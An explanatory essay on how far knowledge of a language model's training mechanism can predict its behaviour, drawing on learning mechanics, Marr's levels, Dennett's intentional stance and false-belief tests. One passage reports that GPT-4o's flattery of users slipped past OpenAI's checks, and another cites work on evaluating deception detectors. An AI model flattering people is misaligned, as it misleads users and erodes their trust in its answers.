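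Knowing a mechanism completely does not necessarily let us forecast its behaviour, even when the rule is very simple. For example, one rule halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this until the number reaches 1 takes 10 steps from 26 and 111 steps from 27. The rule determines every step, but nobody knows a formula for the number of steps.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists for language models. Transformers that write out enough steps can solve every problem in P. A method that could predict the final answers of all such transformers in far fewer sequential steps could therefore solve every problem in P in far fewer sequential steps, and most complexity theorists believe that this is impossible for some of those problems. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program, and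 Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop.

These results rule out only a method that works for every transformer and every prompt, so forecasts of averages or about particular models may still be possible. Some forecasts don't need the weights. For example, anyone who has used an assistant can predict what it will say when asked for the capital of France.

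### The case for building up from the mechanism

Simon and colleagues think that a theory can start from the equations of training and still be useful. They call such a theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that study how forces move objects. They point out that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. In this sense, the black box Lewis-Kraus describes is transparent. The obstacle to a theory is complexity. Billions of weights affect one another's updates, and no one has a simple description of the data.

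Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but a short formula relates its pressure, volume and temperature, and they can derive it by letting the number of molecules go to infinity. Simon and colleagues expect neural networks to be similar. They regard theories that track individual weights in practical systems as "all but hopeless", and look for laws about coarse quantities instead.

In one of their examples, the learning rule alone supplies a number. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like a parabola, ½λw², where w is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

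new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w

If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends up half as far away. If λ is 25, the factor is −1.5 and the swings grow. They grow whenever λ is above 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on small images, using the whole dataset for every step. The largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. Later work explained that it stays there because the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions.

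This result is impressive given how little information it uses, but it is far from a prediction of what a chatbot will do. Researchers still can't explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks, and they haven't fully extended the theory to small random batches and adaptive methods such as Adam. Two networks that have learned completely different things could also have the same curvature.

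Simon and colleagues are also encouraged by behaviour that different designs share. Two types of image generator, one of them a transformer, produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise. This similarity suggests that a simple explanation exists. But it also suggests that the pictures depend mainly on the training data, which makes it less helpful to a forecaster who knows only the architecture.

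They want the theory to include an account of where it breaks down, and expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks. They also leave questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits inside trained networks. As an example, they point out that it is hard to write a formula for telling dogs from cats by their pixels. People train networks for such tasks because they can't write the formula, so a theory made of compact formulas is unlikely to describe what those networks have learned. Interpretability still relies heavily on human judgement and has few general laws.

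Critics say that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers now have far more phenomena to study and can test ideas quickly, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. They concede that a theory of whole language models will take considerable time, but expect theories of the parts to be useful before then. They disagree with critics who say a theory of the data would be enough, though they agree that one is needed. They also think people will want a theory they can understand, even if AI systems work one out first, because overseeing those systems requires it.

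These replies are good reasons to keep working on the theory, but not to expect it to replace the other approaches. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, and place learning mechanics furthest from psychology.

### Why higher-level descriptions can still be needed

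In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that people could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Physicists had all the laws needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures, about 30 years before they explained it. Large systems can also lack a symmetry that their laws have. For example, living things make only one of the left- and right-handed forms of sugar molecules, although the laws treat both alike.

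The attention heads in one layer of a transformer have the same layout and start from random weights, so we can't tell from the architecture which of them will become an induction head. Induction heads don't appear in the equations either, so Olsson and colleagues had to find them in trained networks before they could predict how a change to the architecture would affect them.

Anderson's examples suggest that people often need to see a phenomenon before they know what to derive. They don't prove that higher-level facts are impossible to derive, because physicists eventually explained superconductivity from the laws they had.

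The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be understood at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The way Claude breaks lines of text shows how the levels differ.

| Level | Question | Line breaks in Claude | What it could help to predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
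| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Start a new line when the next word won't fit | Where lines will end in a new text |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Place position and line length on curves and compare them by rotation | Which lengths it will confuse |
| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Particular heads and weights | What will happen if someone removes a head |

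The curves are a compromise between using too many dimensions and too few. Astral Codex Ten's rough explanation is that giving every position its own dimension would use up 100 dimensions on a line of 100 characters, while a single dimension would not separate the positions finely enough. The network uses six. Someone repairing a fault in the circuit would need these details, but they aren't necessary for predicting where the next line will end.

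Marr's levels can describe either the training process or the trained network, and confusion between the two explains part of the public quarrel. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that earlier work on machine learning applied the levels to training, where the algorithm is the learning rule and the implementation includes the architecture. Karpathy's 200 lines contain the complete learning rule, but not the algorithm that a trained network uses to break lines of text or play chess.

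The best-known defence of predicting a system's behaviour from its aims is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how a player might predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player traces the electrical processes through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player follows the program and assumes that it runs as intended. From the intentional stance, the player works out which move would be best, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett observed that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so the only practical method was to assume that the computer would play sensibly.

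Karvonen's chess network is a language-model version of the same example. Multiplying out all its weights gives the exact probabilities of its next move. Knowledge of its internal board gives less detail, but was enough to predict which moves it would treat as legal after he erased a piece. An opponent who knows nothing about the weights or the internal board can still expect it to capture an undefended queen, but must be right about its goal. The network learned to continue human games, including weak ones, so an opponent who assumed that it always tried its best to win would not have foreseen its poor results from scrambled boards.

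In *The intentional stance*, Dennett later imagined Martians without our practical limits, who could predict the closing value of the Dow Jones index days ahead by following subatomic particles. They would never need to think of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. Dennett argues that they would still miss real patterns in human behaviour, which appear only when we describe people in terms of beliefs and aims. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) reports his further conclusion that intentional acts are abstract and so can't be found at the physical level.

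Dennett's patterns are unnecessary for predicting single events, since the Martians could predict each one just as well without them. Developers can already compute a finished model's response to any prompt, which puts them in much the same position as the Martians. But they can't try every prompt, and OpenAI's checks missed GPT-4o's flattery because nobody had included a test for it. To choose tests, developers need some idea of what might go wrong, and a higher-level description such as "the model flatters people" covers countless prompts that have no particular words in common.

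Using such descriptions doesn't require settling whether a model has a mind. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that when models invent names for new things, beliefs and intentions explain this more easily than implementation details do. Some philosophers would count that as evidence that the models really have beliefs. Dennett held in 1971 that the prediction is the same whether one speaks of a computer's beliefs or of its stored information.

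### From "it predicts the next token" to "it cannot"

People also use the mechanism to argue that language models can't reason or understand, because all they do is predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the re-description fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability because its operations can be described in simpler terms. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, agrees that the argument is too easy. By the same reasoning, computers couldn't do linear algebra because they are only logic gates, and people couldn't think because their brains only move chemicals around.

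Another mistake in the argument is to equate the task that shaped a system with what the system learned in order to do it. Astral Codex Ten compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction. But people do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction, and some take vows of celibacy. Similarly, training on next-token prediction selects whatever computation lowers the loss, and to predict the answer to a sum, a model may actually add the numbers.

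Very different computations can score equally well on the training objective for the same text. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. If the text contains sums for 10,000 of them, a table of memorised answers and a program that adds will both predict those answers perfectly. On all 810,000 pairs, the table will get 1.2% right and the program 100%. Nanda's networks went from memorising answers to computing them while the objective stayed the same.

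An argument that a model can't do something therefore needs more than the name of its training task. The proofs about TC0 meet this standard because they cover every possible setting of the weights. Klein attempts something similar by looking for properties that stay the same whatever a transformer computes. He argues that transformers can at best process information as an ordered list, whereas human language relies on richer structures such as graphs. He concludes that transformers model the text they learned from, not the human abilities that produced it.

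Klein calls the paper a draft he isn't entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument. A probe that finds a chessboard inside a network wouldn't refute him, because he distinguishes between containing facts about a structure and computing in the format of that structure. Even if he is right, his argument mainly concerns how models use language. He accepts that they use it in ways strikingly similar to ours, so a forecaster can't infer from the difference in method alone that a model will fail a particular task.

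The training task still affects the errors. Ku and colleagues report another example of the probability effect that McCoy and colleagues predicted. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29. The number 30 is more common in text, and nothing else about the task makes 29 much harder. GPT-4 is an old model, and the less common answer was harder for it but not impossible.

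Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also reject arguments that models lack genuine cognition because their objectives are simple. They add that failures can still reveal differences between models and people.

### When a human comparison fails

Treating a model as a person can also mislead, and may do so without warning. Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand false beliefs. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a character who has only read the label will expect chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ullman gave GPT-3.5 this kind of story in 2023, and it answered correctly. He then made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. This version is easier for a person, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character had been fooled.

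The first test measures a general ability in people because of how people come to pass it, but a model can pass for other reasons, such as having read similar stories. Familiarity with such stories isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4 also did well above chance on newly written tests. Pi and colleagues traced many of the errors to the models' poor grasp of physical situations, and many disappeared when they stated what a transparent bag implies. The models could keep track of beliefs better than the failures suggested, but someone relying on the comparison with people would not have predicted the failure or the remedy. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may handle the transparent bag well, but their success on familiar tests would not by itself establish that.

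Dennett warned of this risk with chess computers. A prediction based on aims assumes a good design, so it can't anticipate a flaw in the design. Language models are also harder to predict because, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), their apparent beliefs change easily with the context, and they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This difficulty is much less serious with people or animals. A forecaster who learns what a model "believes" in one conversation may therefore be wrong about the next.

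*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that we should examine how language models work before describing them in human terms, because they behave so much like people but are built so differently. By contrast, saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed is harmless, because nobody goes on to treat the watch as a person.

Knowledge of the mechanism can show where comparing a language model to a well-read human is likely to mislead. One common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes the network the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 instead of the eleven letters. Someone relying on the comparison would expect the model to count the letters easily, but knowing about the tokens gives a reason to check. That knowledge isn't enough to predict how often the model will be wrong, because a model can also learn spellings from text that spells words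 out.
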